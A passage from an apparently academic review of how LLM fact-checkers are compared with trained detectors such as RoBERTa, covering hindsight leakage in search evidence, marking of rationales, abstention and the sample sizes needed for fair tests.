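| HoVer (facts from several Wikipedia articles) | 61.7 | 68.8 | +7.1 |
| LIAR-New | 63.6 | 69.7 | +6.1 |
| FEVER | 89.2 | 88.6 | −0.6 |
| LIAR | 50.7 | 44.8 | −5.9 |
| Rumors (from Snopes) | 80.7 | 69.5 | −11.2 |
| PubHealthTab (health claims with tables) | 49.3 | 30.8 | −18.5 |

The gain on HoVer makes sense because its claims combine facts from several articles, and GPT-4 is less likely to have memorized them all. LIAR-New contains more recent claims than LIAR, so GPT-4 was more likely to need a search to check them. The loss on PubHealthTab is harder to explain, though a web search may not find the table that the dataset pairs with each claim, or anything equivalent.

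Search can also mislead a model by returning pages that are on topic but don't settle the claim, as may have happened in searches of the full Wikipedia for FEVER's "not enough information" claims. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *ZoFia*, argue that a single LLM with search tends to treat whether it can find a story as a sign of whether the story is true. Their system therefore assigns text analysis and claim checking to different LLM agents, then has two more argue for opposite verdicts.

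More searching does not necessarily help. Pavlíček and colleagues built an agent that chooses its own searches and decides when to stop, and compared it with a simple version that searches once. On 714 new claims from FEVER and FEVER 2.0, the agent made almost nine model calls per claim and was 54.2% accurate, while the simple version made about one call and was 55.7% accurate. The 95% interval for the difference runs from the agent being 5.2 points worse to 2.1 points better, which rules out a large benefit for this agent on Wikipedia claims. The agent also ended up with complete evidence for fewer claims.

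On 100 AVeriTeC claims with the full collections, the agent led 42% to 36%, but the difference could be due to chance. A stronger LLM might also search better than this 9-billion-parameter model.

### Evidence published after the claim

A search today can return pages published after a claim was made. A model that uses these pages may judge the claim correctly, but its score then overstates how well it would have done at the time. Lu and Setiawan used their masking test to check for hindsight in the model's memory, and their second experiment to check for it in the retrieved evidence.

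Schlichtkrull and colleagues intended AVeriTeC to exclude evidence published after the claim, and they write that all of its evidence would have been available beforehand. Lu and Setiawan found a reliable publication date for 2,232 of the answers in AVeriTeC, and 419 of these (19%) were dated after the claim. They did not check a sample of the dates by hand, so the true share may be somewhat different.

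Qwen3-14B then labelled 2,513 AVeriTeC claims as supported or refuted, using up to five pieces of evidence for each. In one condition, the evidence could have any date. In the other, it had to be verifiably no later than the claim. Accuracy was 84.4% with all the evidence and 78.2% with the date-restricted evidence, a gap of 6.3 points before rounding.

| Claims | Number | Earlier evidence only (%) | All evidence (%) | Gap (points) |
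|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence shown to be earlier | 1,361 | 74.6 | 83.5 | 9.0 |
| Some earlier evidence | 1,152 | 82.4 | 85.5 | 3.1 |
| All | 2,513 | 78.2 | 84.4 | 6.3 |

For the first group, the model had no evidence in the "earlier" condition, so the 9.0-point gap measures the benefit of having some evidence rather than none. The model had evidence in both conditions only for the second group, so Lu and Setiawan take that group's 3.1-point gap as the upper limit for hindsight in the strict sense. It is an upper limit because the "earlier" condition also leaves out pages that they could not date, some of which a fact-checker could have read at the time.

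The paper's introduction describes the 3.1 points as a part of the 6.3, but they are the gap within one group. Each group contributes to the overall gap in proportion to its size:

(1,361 ÷ 2,513) × 9.0 + (1,152 ÷ 2,513) × 3.1 ≈ 4.9 + 1.4 = 6.3

Strict hindsight therefore accounts for at most about 1.4 of the 6.3 points. The other 4.9 points may also include some hindsight, since some of the evidence in the first group is later than the claim, but the dates are too incomplete to say how much. In the unrestricted condition, 32% of the evidence was demonstrably early enough and 8% had a reliable later date. Another 40% was dated only by an archive copy made after the claim, which does not show when the page first appeared. The remaining 20% had no date.

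Earlier evidence was also useful. Without any evidence, Qwen's accuracy on all the claims was 75.3%. If the model does as well with an empty evidence list as with no list, its accuracy on the 1,152 claims in the second group would have been about 76% without evidence. On that estimate, earlier evidence added about 6 points and the remaining evidence another 3.

The classifier that Lu and Setiawan trained on Qwen's activations was 1 point less accurate when it was trained with all the evidence than with the earlier evidence alone. Its failure to benefit from later evidence is not much of a strength, because it made so little use of evidence of any date. But later evidence can distort a comparison between a prompted LLM that uses it and a trained detector that mostly does not, because it raises only the LLM's score.

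On QuanTemp++, a dataset of claims about numbers, the gap between the two conditions was only 0.05 points. Only about 4% of the dataset's evidence dates from after the claim, and for 70% of the claims the model got the same evidence in both conditions. The result therefore cannot show whether the model would have used later evidence if there had been more of it.

The most damaging kind of later evidence is the fact-check itself. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych examined datasets such as MultiFC in a 2022 study, *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*. According to Lu and Setiawan's summary, the evidence in these datasets often comes from the article that announced the verdict, so a model can copy the verdict without checking the claim. Pavlíček and colleagues add that the study found leaked evidence of this kind for most of the misinformation claims in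 one dataset.

AVeriTeC's organisers had the same problem in 2024, when they found that the document collections for some of the newer claims included fact-checks of those claims. They have since released corrected collections, but the competition scores come from the original ones. Lu and Setiawan removed fact-checking sites before their experiment, so their 6.3 points should not include verdicts copied from those sites.

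### Search filters that let later pages through

An obvious remedy is to tell the search engine to return only pages from before the claim. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using about 390 forecasting questions whose answers are now known. For each question, they collected roughly 100 pages with the date filter set to the day the question opened. An LLM then rated how much information from after that date each page contained.

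| Share of questions with at least one page that | Google (%) | DuckDuckGo (%) |
|---|---|---|
| gave major later information | 71 | 81 |
| directly revealed the answer | 41 | 55 |

The LLM's ratings matched those of human annotators on 76% of a sample of 134 pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings. The figures are therefore approximate, but the problem is clearly common. El Lahib and colleagues describe four ways in which later information gets through:

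- **Updated pages.** A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- **Links to other stories.** An article from 2016 about North Korea had a "related articles" section that mentioned a missile launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** A page marked as last updated in 2020 stated that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- **Missing events.** A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which suggests the answer to a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

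The order of search results can also reveal information about later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* shows that a search for "October 7", restricted to pages from before 2022, returns prominent results about conflict in the Middle East. A similar search for "June 18" returns mostly general pages about the date. Even if the pages are old, the search engine seems to rank them by what became important later.

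El Lahib and colleagues used the Brier score to measure how later information affected forecasts. The score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. On 93 questions, an LLM scored 0.24 with pages free of later information and 0.11 with the pages that revealed the most about the answer. The average benefit over all questions would be smaller, because the researchers chose questions for which at least one page revealed the answer.

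Choosing events from after the model's knowledge cut-off does not stop later information from reaching the model through search. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, tested three LLMs on 827 questions that were settled after every model's cut-off. They split each model's explanation into individual statements, estimated how much each one influenced the forecast, and calculated the share of that influence that came from information dated after the forecast date. The share was below 1% without search and 17% to 19% with date-filtered search. It fell to between 3% and 4% when the system also checked the date of each statement and discarded the later ones.

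Both studies concern forecasting, where nobody knows the answer on the cut-off date. Many claims are about past events, so later pages probably matter less in fact-checking. But El Lahib and colleagues point out that AVeriTeC and the fact-checking system DEFAME also depend on date filters. This may be how some of the later pages got into AVeriTeC. The researchers recommend searching a stored copy of the web from before the cut-off date, which would keep later updates out of the evidence, though not out of the model's memory.

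## Human marking of explanations and abstentions

Almost all the scores above come from comparing a system's verdict with a label. An LLM can also explain its verdict or decline to give one, but it gets no credit for either under this scoring. Thibault and colleagues conclude that such scores are not enough to compare LLMs with detectors that only return a label.

Their argument starts from answers that didn't match the label but seem reasonable. One, from FEVER, is the objection that Vietnam is a country, not just a place. Another concerns a statement in LIAR-New that PolitiFact rated false because it appeared with a fake video. The dataset includes only the statement, which doesn't mention the video and would be true on its own.

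The explanation an LLM writes for its verdict lets a reader see whether the model misread the claim, lacked a fact or understood the claim differently from the fact-checker. If a trained detector also answers "true" to the statement from the video, its output does not show why.

### Marking the rationales

To find out how common such cases are, two of the authors marked rationales from LLMs with web search as wrong, not wrong, or open to interpretation. GPT-3.5 generated the rationales for FEVER, and GPT-4 generated the others. MM-COVID is a set of claims about COVID-19.

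| Dataset | LLM's verdict and the label | Rationales marked | Agreed valid | Agreed invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR-New | differ | 100 | 55 | 30 |
| LIAR-New | match | 100 | 76 | 1 |
| FEVER | differ | 100 | 38 | 34 |
| MM-COVID | differ | 70 | 39 | 3 |
| MM-COVID | match | 100 | 89 | 0 |

When the verdict matched the label, the rationale was hardly ever wrong. When it didn't match, the rationale was often acceptable anyway.

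The figure of 55 is less solid than the others. The two annotators at first agreed on only 60 of those 100 rationales, 38 of which they both considered valid. They then discussed the other 40 and settled on a single mark for each, which added 17 valid ones. They did not do this for the other rows. (For the MM-COVID mismatches, the paper gives an agreement rate of 44%, but 42 agreed cases out of 70 make 60%.)

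The annotators also accepted answers for very different reasons. One MM-COVID claim says that Donald Trump was wrong to describe people with lupus as not vulnerable to COVID-19. The claim is labelled "false", apparently because the fact-checkers were rating Trump's statement. The LLM judged the whole sentence and correctly answered "true".

Other accepted answers relied on later evidence. In September 2020, fact-checkers rejected a claim that a Lysol label said the disinfectant had been tested against the new coronavirus. Lysol later had such a product, so the LLM answered "true". In April 2022, PolitiFact rated a claim about rising inflation mostly true, but the LLM rejected it using data from January 2024. Neither answer would have been right when the claim was made.

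At least two of the published examples look like mistakes by the LLM. It rejected the claim "These are 6 of the main differences between flu and coronavirus" because there are more than six differences, but the words "6 of" allow for that. It also accepted the claim that Dakota Fanning is not a model, giving as its reason that she has done some modelling. As described, that reasoning supports rejecting the claim, which matches the dataset's label. Thibault and colleagues do not report how many of the valid rationales fall into each group.

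### What the marks imply for a whole test

The table covers equal numbers of LIAR-New claims where GPT-4's answer matches the label and where it doesn't, but a real test usually has more matches. Suppose GPT-4 matches the label on 70% of 1,000 LIAR-New claims, and the marks in the table are representative of all 1,000.

| | Claims | Agreed valid | Agreed invalid | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
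| Verdict matches the label | 700 | 532 | 7 | 161 |
| Verdict differs from the label | 300 | 165 | 90 | 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 697 | 97 | 206 |

Human markers agree that about 70% of the rationales are valid and 10% are invalid. The other 20% are unresolved, so the share of valid rationales could be anywhere from 70% to 90%.

Thibault and colleagues call label accuracy a reasonable lower bound on an LLM's performance. In this example, the agreed-valid share nearly equals label accuracy, but only because the assumed accuracy is 70%. At 90%, the agreed-valid share is 74%, so label accuracy is a lower bound only if most of the unresolved rationales are valid. That seems likely, because at least one annotator marked the rationale wrong in only 6 of the 100 matching cases. Most of the other disagreements must have been between "not wrong" and "open to interpretation".

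### Is the LLMs' lead understated?

Thibault and colleagues infer that earlier comparisons may understate the lead of LLMs. The marks alone don't establish this, because faulty labels can also lower a trained detector's score, and the team did not re-mark such a detector's errors on the same claims.

If a system's label accuracy is *a*, and a share *v* of its apparent errors are in fact acceptable, its corrected score is

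corrected score = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *v*

Suppose an LLM scores 70% and a trained detector scores 65%. If 55% of the LLM's errors are acceptable (*v* = 55%), its score rises to 86.5%. If 55% of the detector's errors are also acceptable, its score rises to 84.3%, and the LLM's lead shrinks from 5 points to about 2. With *v* at 55%, the lead grows only if fewer than 47% of the detector's errors are acceptable.

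In a test with two labels, if two systems' verdicts on a claim both differ from its label, the verdicts must be the same. So if the LLM's "true" is acceptable for the statement from the fake video, the detector's "true" is too. Running RoBERTa on the 100 mismatched LIAR-New claims would show how many of the 55 accepted verdicts it shares, but Thibault and colleagues do not report such a test.

One could argue that a verdict without a valid reason deserves no credit. A trained detector would probably lose a lot under that rule. On the LIAR-New statements that nobody could judge without more context, RoBERTa matched the label 84% of the time, even though it could not have checked them. But the rule changes what the test measures and settles part of the comparison in advance. It is better suited to a newsroom that needs to give readers an explanation than to a platform that only needs to decide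 which posts to send to a human checker.

*Verifying the Verifiers* comes closest to the missing test, because it corrected the labels used to score both LLMs and a fine-tuned checker. Its scores are macro-F1 on the narrower task of judging whether a document supports a statement, and the LLMs were given no examples.

| System | Original labels | Corrected labels, ambiguous items removed | Change |
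|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | +10.0 |
| MiniCheck (fine-tuned) | 73.4 | 81.2 | +7.8 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | +12.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 | 81.2 | +12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 67.2 | +8.2 |

MiniCheck gained less than any of the LLMs and fell from second to fifth of the nine systems compared, as Thibault and colleagues would predict.

However, the researchers' choice of items to re-examine favoured LLMs. People checked an item only if at least one of four LLMs had disagreed with its label and three LLM judges had approved that LLM's reasoning. They checked 344 of 1,749 items and found 117 mislabelled and 159 ambiguous. If only MiniCheck had disagreed with a wrong label, nobody would have checked that item. The researchers left the four LLMs out of the ranking to avoid bias, but other LLMs probably disagree with the labels on many of the same items. MiniCheck is also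 a fine-tuned LLM with 7 billion parameters, so the result is little evidence about BERT or RoBERTa.

### Whether a good explanation sways the marker

An LLM's rationale may persuade an annotator even when it is wrong. In *LLM-Enhanced Multiple Instance Learning for Joint Rumor and Stance Detection* (2025), ChatGPT's explanations scored higher than human experts' for persuasiveness (4.12 against 3.67) but about the same for soundness (3.67 against 3.63). This is only weak evidence for the concern, because the comparison covered just 10 claims.

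Experiments on how people use LLM answers give more reason for human marking of explanations. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 crowdworkers check claims and found that the workers relied too much on the LLM when its explanation was wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also found that explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers, though inconsistencies in an explanation could reduce this effect.

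People may not notice that an LLM is unreliable even after several conversations with it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with either an LLM that always argued for the right answer or one that always argued for the wrong answer. Without feedback, the LLM that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time.

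The participants in that experiment had no documents to consult, whereas the annotators of LIAR-New had PolitiFact's article. An experiment in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the annotators' situation. The 208 participants saw a claim, an AI verdict and two evidence documents they could open, and decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. They used wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time when an explanation justified the verdict, 32.1% when it described the AI's uncertainty and 35.5% without an explanation, but these differences were not statistically significant. Explanations did make people check less. Only 55% to 57% of the participants who got one opened all the evidence, compared with 83% of the others.

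Experts seem harder to mislead. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among them, most of which they had altered to contain an error. Without help, the specialists judged 60.8% of these correctly. They then reviewed an LLM agent's verdicts and rationales. The published percentages imply that specialists switched to the wrong answer in 4 of the 23 cases where they had been right and the agent wrong, and to the right answer in 32 of the 40 cases where they had been wrong and the agent right. After two more rounds with stronger agents, accuracy reached 90.9%.

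This supports Thibault and colleagues' case. If their annotators had also accepted 4 in 23 invalid rationales, only about 6 of the 55 valid marks on LIAR-New would be mistaken. The estimate is rough, since the tasks differ and the specialists had formed an opinion before they saw the agent's. The LIAR-New annotators also co-wrote the paper, and they knew that every rationale in the first set of 100 did not match the label.

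Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern on existing datasets. After they reviewed the cases where their LLM system disagreed with the label, its estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and from 82.0% to 93.0% on Factcheck-Bench. But reviewing only the disagreements can never lower a score. Thibault and colleagues avoided this problem on LIAR-New and MM-COVID by also marking verdicts that matched the label.

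### Letting an LLM do the marking

Marking rationales by hand is slow, so Thibault and colleagues tried to automate it. They gave GPT-4 the claim, the professional fact-check and the rationale, and asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how much the fact-check and the rationale contradict each other. They specified in the prompt that different conclusions are not necessarily contradictory, for instance if the texts concern different periods. They averaged the scores from five runs and counted a rationale as valid if the average was 3 or less.

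The automatic test agreed with the human marks 68% of the time. Thibault and colleagues point out that this is higher than the 60% agreement between the two annotators. However, the annotators had three options, while the automatic test left out all the uncertain cases. The researchers also chose the cut-off of 3 because it worked best on these same marks.

A program that called every rationale valid would do almost as well. If the test covered only the 85 mismatched cases with a definite mark, the program would agree with the annotators on 55 of them, or 65%. If the test also included the matching cases, agreement would be 81%. Thibault and colleagues themselves advise against using the score as a main measure. The score also can't be applied to a trained detector, which produces no text to compare with the fact-check.

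Later studies have tried other ways to grade explanations:

- **Verdict and reasons together.** In *FACT-AUDIT* (2025), an LLM gives each answer a grade out of ten and may not go above three if either the verdict or the justification is poor. The researchers also report how often a correct verdict comes with a poor justification, which ordinary accuracy hides.
- **Separate qualities.** For *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (2026), GPT-3.5 rated how misleading, informative, sound and readable each explanation was. The researchers checked the first rating against how far the predicted verdicts differed from the labels. This brings back the original problem, because a valid explanation that disagrees with a faulty label looks misleading.
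- **Usefulness to the reader.** *FinGrAct* (2025) uses an LLM to assess how actionable a fact-check's explanation is, and warns that the LLM may make mistakes of its own.

An LLM may also rate explanations more highly when a model like itself wrote them. The study comparing ChatGPT's explanations with those of human experts did not use ChatGPT as a judge for this reason, but Thibault and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge GPT-4.

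### Allowing the LLM to decline

Declining to answer may be the best response to a claim that nobody could judge. Pelrine and colleagues tested this with the prompt that lets GPT-4 abstain by answering 0.5 instead of 0 or 1. On LIAR-New, macro-F1 on the statements it answered was 76.8, 8 points higher than with the original prompt. On LIAR, accuracy was 82.2%, 14 points higher than the best earlier result.

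GPT-4 declined 906 of the statements in LIAR-New, nearly half. The "possible", "hard" and "impossible" marks can be used to check whether it declined the right ones.

| LIAR-New statements | Number collected | Share declined (%) | Accuracy when it had to answer (%) | Accuracy when it could decline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible to judge | 927 | 27 | 91.0 | 94.4 |
| Hard | 581 | 61 | 74.0 | 86.5 |
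| Impossible | 449 | 68 | 71.0 | 91.4 |
| All | 1,957 | 46 | 81.2 | 92.3 |

GPT-4 declined far more of the impossible statements than of the possible ones, but this explains only part of the rise in overall accuracy from 81.2% to 92.3%. If its accuracy within each group had stayed the same, the larger share of possible statements among those it answered would have raised overall accuracy to about 84.6%. The rest of the gain came from declining statements within each group that it would have been more likely to get wrong.

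GPT-4's score of 91.4% on impossible statements is not evidence of good judgement. The model answered about 143 statements that the annotators said lack the context needed to judge them. Most statements in LIAR-New are false, so answering "false" would usually match the label.

On LIAR, GPT-4 judged only 353 of the 1,267 statements (28%) and declined the other 914. It was right on 82.2% of those it judged, or about 290, while the version that had to judge every statement was right on 68.2%, or 864. If coin tosses had decided the 914 declined statements, overall accuracy would have been about 59%. Declining may still be the better policy where a wrong verdict does more harm than no verdict, as Pelrine and colleagues argue, but readers need to know the share of statements judged to interpret the 82.2%.

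A system can reach almost any accuracy by answering only the easiest claims, so two numbers are needed:

share answered = claims answered ÷ all claims

accuracy on answered claims = correct verdicts ÷ claims answered

Suppose one system answers 40 of 100 claims and gets 36 right (90%), while another answers all 100 and gets 75 right (75%). But if the second system is right on 37 of the 40 claims it is most confident about, it does better than the first when both answer 40.

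How often an LLM declines also depends on details that have little to do with the claims. When asked for scores from 0 to 100, GPT-4 declined to score 107 of the LIAR-New statements in French translation but fewer than ten in English.

### How a trained detector can decline

Trained detectors can abstain too. Users of a fine-tuned encoder can set a threshold, such as 0.8, and accept only verdicts with a higher probability. A text rated 0.93 fake would then get a verdict, and one rated 0.58 fake would go to a person. Raising the threshold reduces the share of texts that get a verdict, so researchers can set it to match the share that an LLM answers.

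Pelrine and colleagues made a start on such a comparison. They removed the LIAR-New statements that GPT-4 had scored from 49 to 51 out of 100, and those to which RoBERTa had given a probability from 0.49 to 0.51. GPT-4's macro-F1 rose from 60.5 to 64.3, while RoBERTa's hardly changed, from 60.3 to 60.7. (The paper also reports that RoBERTa's accuracy rose to 80.4%, which must be a misprint, because it was no higher than 76.3% in any of the three groups of statements.)

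The researchers see this as a sign that GPT-4's uncertainty is informative. But the same narrow band probably removed very different numbers of statements for the two systems. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 71.3% to 81.1%, which is possible only if at least 12% of its verdicts were removed. LLMs tend to give round numbers such as 50, whereas RoBERTa's probabilities can take any value and may rarely fall in a band two hundredths wide around the middle. A fairer test would remove the same share of statements for each system, starting with those it was least sure of.

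In another experiment, Pelrine and colleagues used Platt's method, which fits a curve to labelled examples, to convert GPT-4's scores into probabilities. On average, these differed from the observed frequencies by 5.9 percentage points. SqueezeBERT, a small encoder trained as a detector, seemed to give even better probabilities, although this depends on how heavily one penalises overconfidence. It was one of the less accurate encoders on LIAR, so a system with mediocre accuracy can still be good at indicating which of its verdicts to trust.

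LLMs can also state their confidence directly. Wojtczak, McQuire and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models in the Cognitive Analysis of Misinformation*, asked OpenAI models and human annotators to judge social media posts and rate their own confidence. The models' confidence correlated with their accuracy on simpler questions (*r* = 0.72) but was a less reliable guide on subjective ones, such as what a post's author intended. A cut-off based on stated confidence would therefore need testing on each kind of question.

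A trained detector's probability reflects how strongly a text resembles the fake or real examples in its training data, so the detector may be confident about a claim that nobody could check. A label-based test can give credit for that confident guess but gives none to an LLM that correctly says the statement can't be judged.

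## What a fair comparison would require

Every study so far has at least one of these distortions. None tests strong systems of both kinds on the same new claims, with the same dated evidence and the same scoring rule. Researchers could run such a test, but its design depends on who will use the results.

### Three questions behind one score

A single accuracy figure cannot serve every reader, because different questions need different tests. A newsroom choosing a fact-checking service wants to know which product gives the best verdicts as sold, including its search tool and whatever its model learned in training. A researcher wants to know which method works better when both get the same information. A platform with a fixed budget and some labelled posts wants the most accurate system it can afford.

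| | Best product as sold | Best method with equal information | Best for a given budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Each system finds its own | The same passages for all | Whatever the budget buys |
| Prior knowledge | Allowed | Screened out as far as possible | Allowed |
| Labelled examples | Whatever the maker used | The same set for all | Fixed amounts, such as 0, 200 and 2,000 |
| Settings | As shipped | Tuned with equal effort | Tuned, with the work charged to the budget |
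| Result | Accuracy on live claims | Accuracy with the same input | Accuracy at each level of spending |

A product can do worse than the model behind it. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand compared the replies of AI bots on X with professional fact-checkers' ratings for a sample of 100 posts. The Grok bot agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, significantly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with each other (64.0%). Versions of Grok accessed through its API agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot did, and their agreement rates were not significantly different from the rate among fact-checkers. The bot's score is the relevant one for users of X, but it understates how well the model can perform.

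A comparison can give an LLM and RoBERTa only roughly equal information, because the LLM has learned from far more text and that knowledge cannot be removed. A test of methods can only reduce this advantage, by choosing claims on which the extra knowledge helps little and including the necessary background in the evidence. If RoBERTa then performs as well as the LLM, it probably did worse before because it lacked knowledge. If the LLM still performs better, it makes better use of the same passages.

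Suppose a platform has $1,000 to classify a million posts, and each label costs 50 cents. At the prices implied by Lee and colleagues' bills, Claude Sonnet 4.6 could classify about 690,000 of the posts. Gemini Flash Lite 2.5 could classify them all for $50, leaving $950 for 1,900 labelled posts to tune its prompt and cut-off. The platform could instead train RoBERTa on almost 2,000 labelled posts, and running it would cost little. It could also train RoBERTa on 1,000 labelled posts and spend the other $500 on sending Sonnet the 340,000 posts RoBERTa classifies with the least confidence. A study that gives RoBERTa 10,000 labels and ignores prices would do little to help the platform choose between these options.

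### New claims and dated evidence

The safest way to keep memorised verdicts out of the test is to freeze every system on the same date and test only on claims published afterwards. This applies to trained detectors too, since their labelled examples may cover the same stories as the test.

Even a new claim may be answerable from older information, so a test of methods also needs a screen like the one He and colleagues used, in which each LLM writes a fact-check from memory. For the trained detector, testers should remove claims that closely match one in its training set. Both screens shrink the test set, and He and colleagues were left with only 154 of their 901 claims. A test of products should keep the claims that these screens would remove and report them separately, because a newsroom benefits when a system's training data already covers the relevant law or an old rumour.

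In a test of methods, every system should get the same passages, all published before the claim, so that better search or hindsight isn't mistaken for better judgement. Dating pages afterwards is laborious. For AVeriTeC, Lu and Setiawan looked for a date in each page's address, then in its publication metadata, then in other date tags, and found none for most of the answers. They also accepted an archive copy made before the claim, since it proves that the page existed by then. Researchers working with new claims could avoid most of this work by saving the relevant pages on the day each claim appears.

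A fair comparison also has to account for passage length, because RoBERTa can take in only about 512 word pieces at once. Testing it on whole web pages would put it at a disadvantage that has little to do with how well it classifies text. A test of methods should therefore use short passages or an encoder that accepts longer texts, but a test of products should keep the limit, because it is a real weakness.

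Sometimes the evidence available on the day will not settle the claim. Lu and Setiawan ask how often good evidence exists that early, since this limits how well any system can perform if it is not allowed to use later evidence. Annotators therefore need to record two labels, one for what the saved pages support and one for what was eventually found. In April 2020, "not enough evidence" might have been the right answer to the laboratory claim about COVID-19, whatever investigators establish later.

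Annotators should also set aside claims that nobody could judge, since guesses on these can favour a trained detector. They need to do this before any system runs, to avoid the bias towards LLMs in *Verifying the Verifiers*.

### Entrants, marking and abstention

Some of the clearest wins on both sides came against weak baselines. A fair test should include at least a fine-tuned encoder such as DeBERTa or ModernBERT, a leading LLM with a good prompt, and a fine-tuned LLM, which would help separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of model type. Where a platform has data on who shared each post, the test should also include detectors that use it. A classifier based on word counts and a program that always answers "false" would show how much of the score can be achieved without understanding the claim.

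For equal tuning effort, each side should get the same number of attempts, the same labelled examples for development, the same money and working hours, and a team that wants it to win. The LLM's team can use the examples to write labelling rules into the prompt and choose a cut-off, and the encoder's team can use them for training. Both teams should fix their settings before they see the test claims. These conditions keep either side from winning because it knew the dataset's conventions while the other had to guess them.

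A more elaborate system can perform worse than a simpler one, as Rothermel and colleagues found when they tested LLMs with web search on VeriTaS claims from early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 with a simple search tool was 89.6% accurate, with an average squared error of 0.18. The same model was 88.3% accurate inside the fact-checking system DEFAME, with an error of 0.28, and only 52.0% accurate inside another system, Loki. A researcher who tested Claude only inside Loki would have badly underrated it. Each team should therefore test several systems on the development claims before choosing which one to enter.

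Markers must judge language models and earlier systems by the same standard, whether or not a system explains its verdicts. If the only labels are "true" and "false", markers can decide whether each label is acceptable for each claim without seeing any system's output. Every system that gives an acceptable verdict gets credit. Several people should mark each claim, because the professional fact-checkers in the Grok study often disagreed. A newsroom that needs explanations can have them marked separately.

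Researchers should compare accuracy at the same share of claims answered, for instance the 50%, 80% and 100% on which each system is most confident, so that no system gains by answering only easy claims. The claims that nobody could judge are useful here because a good system should decline them. The reported cost should include labels, tuning, search fees and operation, or an expensive method will look better than it is.

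### How many claims the test needs

Suppose an LLM and a trained detector classify the same 2,200 claims, and exactly one of them is right on 550 (25%). The LLM alone is right on 308 of these and the detector alone on 242, so the LLM's accuracy is higher by 66 claims, or 3 percentage points. The other 1,650 claims do not affect this difference, because both systems are right or both are wrong on each.

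McNemar's test uses only the 550. According to *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), it is the standard test for comparing classifiers on the same items. If the systems were equally accurate, each would be the one that got it right about half the time, like heads and tails. The test measures how far the split is from even:

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*)

Here *b* and *c* are the numbers of claims that each system alone got right, so χ² is 66² ÷ 550, or 7.9. Equally accurate systems would produce a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so this lead is statistically significant.

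In another sample of claims, the same two systems might be only 40 claims apart, and the test would miss the difference. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning that the test would detect a real gap of the chosen size four times out of five. If *d* is the share of claims on which exactly one system is right and *g* is the gap in accuracy, the number of claims needed is

*n* = (1.96 × √*d* + 0.84 × √(*d* − *g*²))² ÷ *g*²

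The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For *d* = 0.25 and *g* = 0.03, this gives (0.98 + 0.42)² ÷ 0.0009, or about 2,180 claims. With the 154 claims that passed He and colleagues' screen, a test could reliably detect only gaps of about 11 points or more.

| Claims on which exactly one system is right | Needed for a 3-point gap | For a 5-point gap | For a 10-point gap |
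|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 870 | 310 | 80 |
| 25% | 2,180 | 780 | 190 |
| 40% | 3,490 | 1,250 | 310 |

The 25% figure may be too low for systems this different. In the test by Pelrine and colleagues on LIAR, one of GPT-4 and RoBERTa-large was right and the other wrong on 35% of the statements that GPT-4 rated. At that rate, detecting a 3-point gap takes about 3,000 claims if both systems judge the same ones. If each system judged a different set, with accuracies of 70% and 73%, the test would need about 3,550 claims per system.

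In a test with two labels, researchers can estimate *d* before anyone checks a claim by running both systems on unlabelled claims and counting how often their verdicts differ. This works because exactly one system is right whenever they disagree. Medical researchers do something similar when they compare two diagnostic tests. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* bases the number of patients on how often the two tests disagree, and updates that number during the study.

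This also reduces the amount of careful marking needed, because people can measure the lead by marking only the claims on which the verdicts differ, about 550 of the 2,200. Marking a random sample of the rest is enough to estimate each system's overall accuracy and macro-F1. Since McNemar's test compares accuracy, researchers should include similar numbers of true and false claims or also compare macro-F1 by resampling the claims.

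Choosing a sample size from a small pilot is risky. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models* piloted a specialised medical LLM and a general one on 30 cases. The study planned for an 18-point gap and, after allowing for six comparisons between four models, calculated that it needed 156 cases. But in the pilot, only the specialised model was right on 7 cases and only the general one on 4, a gap of just 10 points. Detecting a gap of that size would take about 440 cases.

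### What already exists

Thibault and colleagues propose a routine check called Evaluation Quality Assurance. Researchers would read at least 25 random cases that their system got right and 25 that it got wrong, each with the input, the output and the label. They would also measure known flaws, such as labels that depend on keywords or dates, and state which problems they could not rule out. Researchers who used claims from only one country, for example, should list that as a limit. The report on these checks could be as short as one paragraph in each paper.

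Reading 25 errors is enough to find common problems. If a fifth of a system's apparent errors were due to faulty labels, the chance of seeing none of these in 25 would be about 0.4%. If only one in twenty were due to faulty labels, the chance would be 28%. To compare two systems, it would be more informative to read 25 claims that only the LLM got right and 25 that only the trained detector got right, because such claims determine which system scores higher. Reading examples is a poor way to find a shortcut spread over thousands of texts, so the keyword and date checks are still needed.

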